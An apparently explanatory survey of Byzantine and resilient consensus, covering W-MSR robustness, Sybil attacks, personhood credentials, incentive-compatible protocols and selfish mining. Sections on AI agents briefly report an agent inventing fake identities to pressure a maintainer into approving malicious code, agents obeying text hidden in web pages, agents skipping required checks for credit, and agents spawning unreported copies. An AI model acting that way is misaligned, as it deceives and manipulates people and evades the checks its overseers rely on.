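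An (F + 1)-robust network is enough for agreement if nobody attacks, but an attacker may control the agents that link the groups. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with F = 2 in which the network is 3-robust, but only one member of each of two groups has three neighbours outside its group. If those two members are malicious and never change their values, the other members of each group hear from too few agents outside it to change their own values.

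They therefore also count the linking agents. A network is *(r, s)-robust* if at least one of these statements is true for any two separate groups:

- Every member of the first group has at least r neighbours outside it.
- Every member of the second group has at least r neighbours outside it.
- The two groups together have at least s members with r or more neighbours outside their own group.

The main theorem covers malicious attackers, which can't equivocate. With at most F of them in the whole network, W-MSR guarantees agreement if and only if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. The eight-agent network is (2, 2)-robust, so it can tolerate one malicious agent.

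To see why the condition is necessary, suppose a network doesn't meet it. Then two groups contain at most F linking agents in total, and each group has at least one member that isn't a linking agent. The attacker takes over all the linking agents. One group starts at 0, the other at 10 and everyone else in between, and the attacker's agents never change their values. The honest members of each group hear from at most F outsiders and discard all of those outsiders' values, so they stay at 0 and 10 and never agree.

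To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose that the largest and smallest honest values approached two different limits. The condition ensures that, among the agents close to either limit, at least one honest agent hears at least F + 1 agents outside its own group. It can't discard all their values, and because every weight has a fixed minimum, it moves at least a minimum distance towards the other group. This repeats until one group has no honest members left, which contradicts the assumption that honest values stay close to both limits.

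### When attackers are spread out

The limit used so far, which LeBlanc and colleagues call the *F-total* model, allows at most F attackers in the whole network. A fixed total makes little sense for a network of thousands of sensors, because the number of faulty sensors is likely to grow with the network. The *F-local* model instead allows at most F attackers among each honest agent's neighbours, so the whole network may contain many more.

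For malicious attackers in the F-local model, a (2F + 1)-robust network is enough for W-MSR to reach consensus. An agent with 2F + 1 neighbours outside its group has at least F + 1 honest ones among them, and it can't discard all of their values. Some less robust networks also work, but the condition can't be relaxed in general, because for every F there is a 2F-robust network on which W-MSR fails.

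The attackers' positions in the network can matter more than their number. In one of the paper's 3-robust networks, the honest agents still reach agreement using W-MSR with F = 1 when two particular agents are malicious, because no honest agent has both as neighbours. With a different malicious pair, the attacker can block agreement.

### When attackers equivocate

Suppose one honest group holds the value 0 and another holds 10, and each member hears at most F honest agents outside its group. Byzantine attackers send −5 to the first group and 15 to the second.

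An agent at 0 can't tell which of its neighbours are the attackers. If they are the agents sending −5, the honest values are all 0 or higher, so the agent must not go below 0. If they are the outsiders with higher values, the honest values run from −5 to 0, so the agent must not go above 0. Its only safe choice is to stay at 0. The agents at 10 face the same dilemma, so neither group ever moves.

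*Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (Vaidya, Tseng and Liang, 2012) uses this argument to prove a condition that the network must meet for any rule that works out an agent's next number only from the numbers it currently holds and hears, however clever its filter. After any set of up to F agents is removed, for any two separate groups among those that remain, at least one group must have a member that hears F + 1 or more of the remaining agents outside its group. In the terms of LeBlanc and colleagues, the remaining network must be (F + 1)-robust. The paper also proves that this condition is sufficient for a simple filter that always drops the F highest and F lowest values.

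The group must therefore have more than 3F members, and each must hear at least 2F + 1 others, but meeting these two minimums doesn't guarantee agreement. Vaidya and colleagues place seven agents, numbered 0 to 6, in a circle where each hears the five before it, which is all but one of the others. With F = 2, this network meets both minimums exactly. Yet if agents 5 and 6 are Byzantine, they can permanently prevent agents 0 and 2 from agreeing with agents 1, 3 and 4.

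In a follow-up report, Vaidya and colleagues give an equivalent condition that is easier to picture. Suppose up to F agents are removed, and then up to F incoming links at each remaining agent, as a filter might do. The surviving links must leave exactly one group whose members can all reach one another but hear nobody outside the group. If there were two such groups, neither would ever learn the other's value.

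The follow-up also covers networks where message delays have no limit. The Fischer–Lynch–Paterson theorem rules out a guarantee of exact agreement there, but approximate agreement is still possible. An agent waits for values from all but F of its neighbours and then filters them. Since it may miss F honest values, the condition now requires 2F + 1 neighbours outside the group instead of F + 1. Each agent must hear from at least 3F + 1 others, and the whole team must have more than 5F members.

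The conditions for networks with no such delays are:

| Attackers | What the network must be | Is this exact? |
|---|---|---|
| At most F in total, malicious | (F + 1, F + 1)-robust | Yes |
| At most F near any honest agent, malicious | (2F + 1)-robust | No, but (F + 1)-robust is the least that could work |
| At most F in total, Byzantine | (F + 1)-robust after removing any F agents | Yes |

### How many links it takes

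Robust networks need many links if F is large. The robustness of a network of n agents is at most n/2, rounded up. For 30 agents the maximum is 15, enough to tolerate seven attackers among each honest agent's neighbours. Linking every agent to every other reaches this maximum with 435 links. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, reach it with 323 and prove that this is the minimum. Their design links half of the agents to everyone, then removes a few of the links within that half. The other agents have no links among themselves.

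The same 30 agents need 428 links, only seven fewer than a full network, to tolerate the maximum of 14 malicious members in total. When Lee and Panagou removed a single link from their minimal networks in simulations with nine and ten agents, the honest agents no longer agreed.

They also prove that any r-robust network, whatever its size, has at least 3r(r − 1)/2 links. To be sure of tolerating one attacker among each honest agent's neighbours, a network must be 3-robust, which requires at least 9 links. To be sure of tolerating seven, it must be 15-robust, which requires at least 315 links.

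A large network can stay sparse if F is small. In *r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, Usevitch and Panagou (2017) study circles in which each agent hears the k agents before it. Such a circle is r-robust with r equal to k/2, rounded up, however many agents it has. With k = 5 the circle is 3-robust, so it tolerates one attacker among the five agents that each honest agent hears. A thousand agents would need 5,000 one-way links, compared with 999,000 if everyone heard everyone. Vaidya's circle of seven has the same pattern, and it failed because it could not tolerate two attackers.

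LeBlanc and colleagues prove that an (F + 1, F + 1)-robust network keeps that property as it grows if each new agent listens to at least 2F + 1 existing agents, no matter which ones. With F = 1, a designer could start with three agents that all hear one another and have every later agent listen to any three existing agents.

Building a network this way also avoids having to test whether it is r-robust. That problem is coNP-complete for arbitrary networks, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time for every network. Checking the definition directly for 30 agents would require examining about 100 trillion pairs of groups.

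If the network is fixed and has too few links, agents can relay values over several steps. Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, show that this lowers the requirement without adding links. The filter has to change because a malicious agent can now alter the values it relays as well as its own, and may produce more than F false values. Each honest agent therefore discards the most extreme values that F agents could together have sent or altered. Other researchers have added protected agents that everyone can trust, or tried to detect attackers and cut them off.

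Moving robots may also have enough links only some of the time. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that W-MSR still works if the network is robust enough at least once in every window of a fixed number of steps. They simulated 14 agents, one of them malicious, and removed about half of the links in nine steps out of ten. The honest agents still agreed, but took longer.

### What an attacker can still do

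The attacker that sent 100 changed the result but never got the honest agents near 100. Their starting values average 4, and they settled on 6. If the attacker had sent −100, they would have settled on 2. An attacker can shift the result slightly further by sending a less extreme value. If it always sends 8, the largest honest starting value, the honest agents settle on about 6.3.

LeBlanc and colleagues write that the attacker in their simulation could bring the group to any value in the range of the honest agents' starting values by staying at that value. This isn't true of every network. The four agents, for example, discard the attacker's value at every step once they are all below 8.

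An attacker can also lie about its starting value but otherwise follow the protocol, and nobody can detect the lie. Pirani and colleagues conclude that no distributed algorithm can in general compute an exact function of everyone's starting values, such as their average, when an attacker is present.

Filtering can also discard honest agents' values. Suppose ten honest agents all hear one another and use F = 3, with seven holding 0 and three holding 30. The seven discard the other three agents' values at every step, while those three gradually move towards 0. The group settles on 0, although the starting values average 9. Pirani and colleagues describe the same effect when agents use filtering to minimise a shared cost function. If the few agents with unusual cost functions are spread thinly enough, the others ignore them completely.

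The guarantee also assumes that any value between the honest agents' values is acceptable. That is reasonable for temperature readings, but if two drones plan to pass a tower on opposite sides, a path between theirs could hit the tower.

### More than one number

Agents that need to agree on a position in a plane could run W-MSR on each of its two coordinates separately. Suppose three honest robots at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10) need to meet inside the triangle they form. Filtering keeps each coordinate between 0 and 10, but this allows any point in a square, including (9, 9), which is well outside the triangle.

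To stay inside the triangle, or its equivalent for more robots, each agent can move towards a *safe point*, which is certain to lie among the honest positions whichever F of the positions the agent has received are false. Pirani and colleagues report that, for up to eight dimensions, a safe point always exists if the agent has at least (F + 1)(d + 1) positions, where d is the number of dimensions. For one attacker in a plane, that is six positions.

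Finding a safe point can be harder than guaranteeing that one exists. With 100 positions in eight dimensions, a safe point exists even if ten of the positions are false. But the best computing method in the survey is guaranteed to find one only if the number of attackers, F, is at most n/d², rounded up, minus one, where n is the number of positions and d is the number of dimensions. In this example, the limit is one attacker.

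## What if one attacker can pose as many participants?

All the limits on traitors so far, from n > 3f to the F faulty neighbours in W-MSR, are stated in numbers of participants, so they protect a group only if nobody can take part under several names. In the W-MSR example, a second attacker was enough to pull an honest agent outside the honest range, and one machine using two names could have done the same.

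In an aircraft, fixed wiring prevents one attacker from posing as many participants, because each line leads to one processor. On the internet, anyone can generate another key and present it as another participant. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) named the attack and argued that a large open group can't reliably prevent it without an authority that vouches for its members.

### One machine, nineteen members

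Suppose ten computers run a protocol that needs n ≥ 3f + 1. Nine are honest and an attacker owns the tenth. If the membership is fixed, the group can tolerate three traitors and has only one. Now suppose that anyone can join by registering a key, and that the group recalculates f as it grows. Each honest computer registers once, but the attacker keeps registering:

| Names the attacker registers | Members in total | Faulty members tolerated | Result |
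|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | The guarantee holds |
| 4 | 13 | 4 | The guarantee holds |
| 5 | 14 | 4 | The guarantee is lost |
| 19 | 28 | 9 | The attacker is a quorum by itself |

In PBFT, a group of 28 needs 19 matching votes for a decision, so the attacker in the last row needs no honest votes. If the group had kept its original quorum of seven, the attacker would have needed only seven names.

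Suppose each dishonest machine can register g names and each honest machine registers one. The condition n > 3f then requires honest machines to outnumber dishonest ones by more than 2g to 1. With g = 1, this is the usual requirement that more than two-thirds of machines be honest. With g = 5, fewer than one machine in eleven can be dishonest. Douceur uses a rougher rule, in which a system that tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities tolerates only a fraction φ/g of faulty machines. With φ = 1/3 and g = 5, that is one in fifteen.

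### What a stranger can prove

Without a trusted authority, a computer can check that two names belong to different machines only by setting a task that one machine couldn't do alone. Douceur considers three such tests. The computer can require the machine behind each name to reply quickly, store a large block of incompressible data, or solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation.

The test must be easy enough for the weakest honest member to pass, so an attacker with k times that member's resources can pass k tests at once and appear as k members. An attacker who wants to appear as 19 members needs a machine 19 times as powerful as the weakest honest computer. A server could easily be that much more powerful than an old laptop.

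The tests must also happen at the same time. Otherwise, even a slow machine can solve one puzzle as Alice, the next as Bob, and so on without limit. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for excerpts of the stored data. But honest members would then have to fill most of their storage with that data.

Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a computer accepts anyone whom three existing members vouch for. Three colluding attackers can then add any number of invented members, and so can one attacker strong enough to pass three tests at once. A weaker attacker can still succeed if the members test newcomers at different times. With twelve honest members, it can show a different name to each group of three, and the computer will accept all four names.

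### If names are free

If a group doesn't limit names at all, it can't tolerate even a tiny fraction of traitors. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023) prove this in *Permissionless Consensus*, even for a group where messages arrive on time and everyone is always active. Their proof compares three cases, given here for ten generals. In each case, the generals see letters from 18 names, nine for retreat and nine for attack.

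1. Nine honest generals favour retreat. The tenth is a traitor who invents nine generals in favour of attack and makes each of them follow the protocol. The honest generals must retreat.
2. Of the nine names in favour of retreat, only Anna is an honest general, and the traitor has invented the other eight. Eight of the names in favour of attack are honest generals, and he has invented the ninth. Anna sees the same letters as in the first case, so she retreats. The other eight honest generals must therefore retreat too.
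3. Everything looks the same as in the second case, but Anna is also a traitor and only pretends to favour retreat. All eight honest generals favour attack, so they must attack. But they see the same letters as in the second case, where they retreated.

No protocol can satisfy all three cases. The proof uses at most two traitors, regardless of group size, so it holds even when traitors make up only 0.2% of a group of a thousand. Signatures don't help, because the traitor holds a valid key for every identity he has invented.

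The impossibility comes from the attacker's extra names. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden cite an earlier result that participants can reach consensus without knowing in advance who else is in the group, provided that each has only one name, messages arrive on time and fewer than a third are Byzantine.

### Replacing the head count

One remedy is *certified membership*, in which an authority gives each participant a single identity. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, researchers cite this solution most often. However, Douceur offers no method for ensuring that the authority gives nobody more than one identity. A system can also depend on an authority without its designers intending it. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses and so relied on the central allocation of those addresses. A proposed privacy feature would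 have largely bypassed that allocation.

Bitcoin uses *proof of work* instead. Participants compete to solve computational puzzles, and the winner adds the next block of transactions to the shared record. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden model this as a lottery in which a participant's computing power, or *hashrate*, determines how many draws it gets. A participant with a hashrate of five gets five draws. If it splits that hashrate equally among five names, each gets one draw, so it gains nothing. Proof of work requires that attackers control less than half of the total hashrate.

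Proof of work makes extra names useless, but it doesn't protect a group from an attacker who has more computing power than everyone else combined. If the nine computers in the example are equally powerful and the attacker's machine is 19 times as powerful as each of them, the attacker has 19/28 of the hashrate, or about 68%, even under a single name.

In *proof of stake*, a participant's influence depends on how much of the system's cryptocurrency it has locked up. Suppose the nine honest participants have 10 coins each and the attacker has 40. The attacker then has 40/130 of the stake, or about 31%, whether it uses one name or forty. With 45 coins it would reach a third. Unlike hashrate, stake is publicly recorded, so a protocol can calculate two thirds of the total and hold PBFT-style votes.

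But participants who sell their coins still have their old keys. An attacker can buy those keys cheaply and use them to write an alternative history, starting from a time when the keys still carried votes. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that every proof-of-stake protocol is vulnerable to this *long-range attack* if it uses only cryptographic tools that work quickly and give the same output whenever they are run. Keys that expire can prevent the attack.

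### Open, partly open and fixed membership

A group's guarantees also depend on how much information the protocol has about who is taking part. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden distinguish four settings, and the table gives the share that attackers must stay below in each for consensus to be possible. This is a share of a resource such as hashrate or stake in the first three rows, and a share of the members in the last. All four limits assume signatures.

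| Membership | Example | Messages on time | Messages late until an unknown time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open: the protocol doesn't know who is active | Bitcoin | Half, using randomness | Impossible |
| Partly open: there is a list of members, but they may be offline | Ouroboros | Half, using randomness | Impossible |
| Partly open: there is a changing list, and all honest members on it are online | Algorand | Half | A third |
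| Fixed: the list never changes | Tendermint | Half | A third |

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that with open membership, any protocol that doesn't use randomness can run forever, even if messages arrive on time and the attackers control a tiny share of the resource and only delay messages or crash.

The two impossible entries remain impossible even if everyone is honest, because members who have left look just like members whose messages are late. If message delays split a group of ten into two groups of five, a protocol that allows members to leave must let each half decide alone, and the halves may disagree. With a fixed list of ten and a quorum of seven, both halves would wait.

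Proof-of-stake protocols have generally worked less well than proof-of-work protocols when participants come and go. *Beyond Worst Case Consensus In The Era Of Blockchains* (Efron, 2026) presents a model in which proof-of-stake protocols can handle this as well as proof-of-work protocols.

### One credential per person

Computing power and money are unevenly distributed, so a vote weighted by either favours whoever has most. An alternative is to count people, and *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes digital credentials that let people prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a tax authority, gives each person at most one. A website can check whether someone has already used their credential there, but it can't trace them to other sites. An AI system can't easily obtain a credential if the issuer requires people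 to appear in person or show a physical document.

This still doesn't mean one identity per person. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that no single organisation controls access, but one person can then get a credential from each. A website may also allow several accounts per credential. With three issuers and four accounts per credential, one person could control 12 accounts. If every dishonest person did this and every honest person used only one account, a vote that needs more than two thirds of accounts to be honest would require fewer than one person in 25 to be dishonest. People might also lend or sell their credentials, which regular re-authentication would make harder but not impossible.

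A credential also does not determine how many AI agents its holder may run. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, offers a toolkit called AgentKit that lets verified people delegate their ID to agents (The Defiant, *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*). According to BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain company's blog, one person can authorise several agents, and each platform sets its own limits, such as five free trials per person.

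The right limit depends on what the agents are doing. A ticket seller may want to sell each person two seats, however many agents they send. A company that has ten agents check one another's work has a good reason to run all ten. But if agents from different owners vote on a shared decision, that company shouldn't get ten votes just because it started ten agents.

### When the participants are AI agents

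AI agents are especially easy to multiply. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 1.5 million agent accounts in early 2026, but the security firm Wiz found only 17,000 humans behind them. Fortune (2026) reports that a Wiz researcher, Gal Nagli, could register a million agents in minutes. If every account had a vote, a million new accounts would have held 40% of the votes, more than any of the unsigned protocols can tolerate.

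An agent may also invent identities without being told to. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake online identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The maintainer rejected the code.

Many agent identity schemes aren't designed to stop one attacker from posing as many participants. *AgentDID* (2026) lets an agent prove that it controls a particular key and holds certain credentials. This prevents a stranger from impersonating the agent, but if one owner registers a hundred agents, they all pass the check. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists such a swarm of individually valid identities among the threats an identity system must handle.

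Copies of an agent can also share one identity. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that hundreds of copies could present the same credential to inflate a vote. Counting each credential once would prevent that. But copies with different message histories might still give different answers under the same credential. The other participants would see this as equivocation, even if nobody meant to deceive them.

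A group can limit each owner's votes only if it knows who owns which agents. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) ties every agent to a verified legal entity, which makes new identities more expensive, but one person can set up several companies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying agents to a human and letting other agents see when several share the same human. It gives an example of Douceur's vouching problem, in which an agent registers many identities and uses them to give itself a good reputation, persuading another agent to deal with it.

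Such links are not yet standard. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, found that only two of 13 proposed Ethereum standards specifically for AI agents had been finalized. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) concludes that open networks still need a systematic way to link an agent's code to a responsible user. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that agents can create others without telling their owner, who may then not know how many agents they have.

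A designer who starts every agent and issues every key can avoid most of this. The membership is then fixed, and the classical limits apply as long as helpers the agents create don't get votes. If outsiders supply some of the agents, the designer should count owners as well. Suppose one owner supplies four agents in a team of ten, and six other owners supply one each. The team can tolerate three Byzantine agents, so the first owner can break the guarantee alone. With one vote per owner, there are seven votes, and the team can tolerate any two dishonest owners.

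## What if participants obey the protocol only when it pays?

Counting owners instead of agents limits how many votes each owner has, but it gives owners no reason to follow the protocol. Suppose ten neighbours store backups of one another's files on their computers. Each could free disk space by deleting the others' files, and would lose nothing as long as nobody checked. An unsigned protocol could tolerate three Byzantine neighbours, but all ten would be Byzantine if they all deleted files.

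A limit on the number of faults is plausible for breakdowns and break-ins, which usually affect a few machines at a time, but much less plausible when every participant is tempted to break the protocol. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) raised this objection in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, about services whose members answer to no central authority. They also rejected the assumption that everyone is selfish, because a protocol that relies on it can be ruined by one broken machine that acts against its own interest.

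### Byzantine, altruistic and rational

The BAR model has three kinds of participant. An *altruistic* participant follows the protocol even when it would benefit from cheating, like the honest participants so far. A *rational* participant deviates if and only if this increases its net benefit, according to a utility function that the designer knows. The function weighs burdens such as bandwidth use against benefits such as having a backup. A *Byzantine* participant is defined as before.

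Aiyer and colleagues define two kinds of protocol, both of which guarantee safety and liveness to every participant that isn't Byzantine. A protocol is *incentive-compatible Byzantine fault tolerant* (IC-BFT) if rational participants also do best by following it exactly. It is *BAR tolerant* if the guarantees hold even when rational participants deviate in whatever ways benefit them. Every IC-BFT protocol is therefore also BAR tolerant.

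To prove that a protocol is IC-BFT, its designers first show that it works if all the non-Byzantine participants follow it. They then show that following it is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no participant can gain by changing only its own behaviour. They do this by checking for every message that nobody gains by omitting it, altering it, sending it early or late, or adding another.

### A backup service for selfish machines

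Aiyer and colleagues built such a backup service, BAR-B, for groups like 30 co-workers or 500 students in a dormitory. A trusted authority decides who may join and ties each member to a key, which keeps out Sybil attackers. The service doesn't rely on any member being altruistic.

A member's computer splits a file into encrypted pieces and sends them to other members, who sign receipts. When the owner asks for a piece, the member storing it must return it, prove that its 30-day lease has expired, or show that the owner has replaced it. Any other signed answer, together with the receipt, is a *proof of misbehaviour*, and the other members evict the member who signed it.

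A member that has deleted a piece might choose not to answer a request for it, and the owner can't prove that the member received the request. BAR-B solves this with a shared record based on PBFT. If a request goes through the record and no answer arrives in time, the members jointly certify that the member didn't answer, which counts as misbehaviour.

Sending whole files through the witness generates a lot of traffic, so the owner first gives the witness a summary of the request and contacts the other member directly. If that member doesn't answer, the owner sends the full request through the witness, and answering then takes more resources. The threat of this is usually enough to get a direct answer. For a 2 MB file, the shortcut reduced traffic to a fifth.

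The witness itself runs on the members' selfish machines, so they need reasons to keep it going:

- A member that is waiting for a message from another ignores everything else from it until the message arrives.
- After a time-out, a member must either repeat the leader's proposal or report that it never received one. The report would normally be shorter, which would reward lying, so BAR-B makes it as long as the longest possible proposal.
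- Members whose time-out messages arrive much too early or too late must do *penance* by sending extra messages to the others.
- Members take turns as leader, because a permanent leader would have no reason to submit anyone else's commands.

Taking turns creates a new conflict between a slow leader, who wants the group to adopt its proposal, and the other members, who want to move on to their own turns. BAR-B therefore excludes the leader from the steps that complete its turn, which raises the minimum group size from 3f + 1 to 3f + 2. In tests, a member stored 100 MB on ten other machines in 219 seconds and could recover the data even if three of them failed.

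### When participants collude

The BAR model counts colluding participants as Byzantine, so two students who cover for each other's deletions count as two of the f Byzantine participants. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) counts colluding participants separately. In a *(k,t)-robust equilibrium*, no coalition of up to k participants can make any of its members better off by deviating, whatever up to t other participants do. With k = 1 and t = 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The t participants may be faulty, or may want something the designer didn't expect. The paper's example is people who shared files even though doing so seemed only to make them worse off.

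The paper also shows how to give participants a reason to cooperate. Several participants each hold a share of a secret number and need all the shares to work it out. If everyone else sends their shares, a participant who withholds their own learns the secret while the others don't. To prevent this, a trusted mediator deals new shares in every round. The shares encode the secret with probability α and a dummy otherwise, and participants can't tell which until they combine them. If someone withholds a share in a dummy round, the others stop and nobody ever learns the secret.

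Suppose a participant values learning nothing at 0, everyone learning the secret at 1, and the best outcome of cheating at 4. Withholding a share is then worth at most 4α. Cooperating is worth 1, so the designer can set α to 1/4, and the participants need four rounds on average. If the best outcome of cheating is really worth 10, withholding can be worth 2.5, more than cooperating, and the protocol fails.

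The participants can replace the mediator with a joint computation in which they exchange messages. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, give the group sizes that make this possible in general:

| Group size | What else the group needs | Members for k = 2, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | Nothing | 10 |
| n > 2k + 3t | Known payoffs and a punishment | 8 |
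| n > 2k + 2t | A broadcast channel* | 7 |
| n > k + 3t | Cryptography* | 6 |
| n > k + t | Cryptography and a registry of public keys* | 4 |

\* A participant may still be able to gain a very small amount by deviating.

A punishment is an action by the others that leaves everyone worse off than if they had all cooperated, such as stopping before anyone learns the secret. With k = 0, the first row becomes the familiar n > 3t. For each of the first four rows, the paper proves that smaller groups fail in at least one game, although they may succeed in others.

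### Selfish mining

Bitcoin miners earn a reward for each proof-of-work block they add to the chain. Under the protocol, they should publish each block at once and build on the longest chain. Eyal and Sirer (2013) showed in *Majority is not Enough* that a minority of miners could earn more than its fair share by breaking these rules, contrary to the conventional wisdom.

In *selfish mining*, a pool of miners keeps a new block secret and builds on it. If the pool finds a second block before the others find one, it is two ahead. When the others come within one block, the pool publishes its whole branch. That branch is longer, so everyone adopts it, and the others' competing blocks earn nothing.

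If the honest miners find a block while the pool is only one block ahead, the pool publishes its block immediately and the two blocks compete. γ is the share of honest miners who build on the pool's block because it reached them first. The pool's block survives if the pool or one of these miners finds the next block.

Both sides waste work, but if the pool's share of computing power, α, is large enough, the others waste proportionally more. Selfish mining beats honest mining when

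(1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ) < α < 1/2.

If every honest miner sees the competing block first (γ = 0), the threshold is 1/3. If half of them build on the pool's block (γ = 1/2), the threshold falls to 1/4. At γ = 0, a pool with 40% of the power gets 48.4% of the blocks in the final chain, while one with 30% gets 27.3% and would get more by mining honestly.

Proof of work's limit of one half assumes that the majority keeps following the rules. But once the selfish pool is above the threshold, each member earns more as it grows. Rational miners therefore have a reason to join, and the pool may become the majority, which would violate that assumption.

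Eyal and Sirer proposed that miners choose at random between competing branches of equal length. This fixes γ at 1/2 and should put the threshold at 1/4. But Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015), in *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, found better strategies, in which a pool sometimes keeps working on its own branch after falling behind. Under the proposed rule, these strategies become profitable once a pool has 23.2% of the mining power. When blocks take time to travel, a miner of any size can profit by deviating from the protocol. Ruling out one way of cheating therefore isn't enough to make a protocol incentive-compatible.

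### Payoffs from outside

In 2025 the blockchain project Qubic tried selfish mining on the cryptocurrency Monero and advertised a "51% takeover". *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025) estimates that Qubic averaged 23.4% of the mining power and exceeded half only briefly. Even in its most active periods it averaged 28.3%, and γ was close to zero, so selfish mining should have earned less than honest mining. Over those periods and the gaps after them, Qubic earned 11,045 blocks, 4% fewer than the 11,505 expected from honest mining.

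Qubic may have wanted more than block rewards. Lee and Kim suggest that the attention from the attack may have had promotional value, although the price of Qubic's token fell by 43% during the period they studied. A designer who knew only the mining rewards would have concluded that Qubic had no reason to attack.

An attacker can also create an outside payoff. Ford and Böhme (2019), in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems*, describe someone who bets on another market that a cryptocurrency will lose value, then attacks the cryptocurrency. The attack loses money inside the system but makes more from the bet. They conclude that an open system designed to withstand only rational participants is insecure. Their argument is an informal sketch, and it may not apply to closed groups whose members are identifiable and can be sued. BAR-B's co-workers and students are much closer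 to such a group than Bitcoin's miners are.

Bribes cause the same problem. *Better Incentives for Proof-of-Work* (2022) points out that a program on another blockchain could pay miners who prove that they broke the rules. A (k,t)-robust equilibrium rules out some side payments, because if no member of a coalition gains from deviating, none has a profit to pay the others with. But a briber from outside the group changes the payoffs and may recruit more than k members.

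BAR-B also assumes that a rational member always expects there to be f Byzantine members who will do whatever hurts it most. In a group of five with f = 1, a leader needs support from three of the other four, so it could save bandwidth by never sending messages to one of them. That member would then ignore the leader, but the remaining three would be enough unless one of them was Byzantine. A leader might take that chance if it didn't expect the worst. A (k,t)-robust equilibrium doesn't need this pessimism, because it requires that deviating bring no gain whatever the t others do.

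### Is a trained agent rational?

Nobody has written down a trained agent's utility function. Its developers may have specified a reward for training, but the trained agent may pursue something else, or nothing consistent. A designer therefore can't do the calculation from the secret-sharing example. Eviction might deter a student who needs a backup, but it is unclear whether it would deter an agent whose task ends in ten minutes.

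Designers have to measure how an agent responds to penalties. They could offer it the same shortcut under several penalties and count how often the agent takes it. That rate might change with the wording of the penalty, the gain from the shortcut or the next version of the model.

Designers still have good reason to treat such agents as rational. If ten agents get credit for finishing quickly, all ten may skip the checks they are supposed to run, and no protocol can tolerate all of its participants being Byzantine. The designer can reduce the incentive to skip checks without knowing the agents' exact goals. For example, the software could run the checks itself and release an agent's answer only afterwards, so that skipping them saves no time. If an agent works for a company, the company can also be fined, since its interests are easier to predict and it can replace the agent.

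One reason to treat AI agents as Byzantine is that the BAR model puts participants "optimizing for an unknown utility function" in that class. Some failures also involve no weighing of costs and benefits. An agent may misread an instruction or obey text hidden in a web page whatever the penalty. Aiyer and colleagues also assume that rational participants will follow any protocol that is a Nash equilibrium, and will keep following it when cheating would gain them nothing, but an AI agent may not have been trained to do either.

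It is safer for a proof to treat self-interested agents as Byzantine, because the proof can't rely on payoffs that nobody knows. But if that makes every agent Byzantine, no theorem applies. A designer can use incentives to make deviation rarer and a Byzantine protocol to tolerate up to f agents that deviate anyway. A low rate of deviation in tests doesn't show that at most f agents will deviate, because ten copies of one model may all follow the protocol in every test and then all deviate when the payoff changes.

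## What if the participants fail together?

A protocol's proven guarantees apply if at most f participants are Byzantine, but the designer has to choose f. Designers usually do this by estimating how often one participant fails and assuming that participants fail independently. That assumption doesn't hold if ten copies of one model all deviate for the same reason.

Suppose a team has seven agents, enough to tolerate two Byzantine members without signatures, and each agent fails on 5% of tasks. If they fail independently, the chance that three or more fail on the same task is

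1 − (0.95⁷ + 7 × 0.05 × 0.95⁶ + 21 × 0.05² × 0.95⁵) ≈ 0.4%.

If every failure instead has one shared cause, such as a misleading sentence in a document they all read, all seven fail together on 5% of tasks. Each agent is as reliable as before, but the team exceeds its limit 13 times as often. Adding agents helps only against the failures that they don't share:

| How the agents fail | Limit exceeded, 7 agents (f = 2) | Limit exceeded, 10 agents (f = 3) |
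|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| All together on 1% of tasks, otherwise independently | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Always together | 5% | 5% |

In the middle row, only a fifth of each agent's failures are shared, but the shared ones account for most of the risk. Engineers call a shared failure a *common-mode failure*.

### Writing the same program several times

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) point out in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that designers of redundant hardware have traditionally assumed that components wear out independently and don't share design faults. Software doesn't wear out, and copying a program also copies its bugs. If several computers run the same faulty program, they vote unanimously for the wrong result.

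One remedy is to write the program several times. In 1834 Dionysius Lardner recommended checking a calculation by having separate people do it, ideally by different methods. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, quotes Lardner and describes his own group's work at UCLA, which began in 1975 and became known as *N-version programming*. Separate teams write N programs from one specification without talking to each other. The programs run side by side, and a voter checks for a result that enough of them share. The method rested on a "fundamental conjecture", as Avizienis called it, that independent work would greatly reduce the chance of identical faults.

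By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Swedish railways used two for signalling around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Some engineers hoped that voting would also save money, because each program wouldn't need to be as reliable as one running alone, and one engineer suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists.

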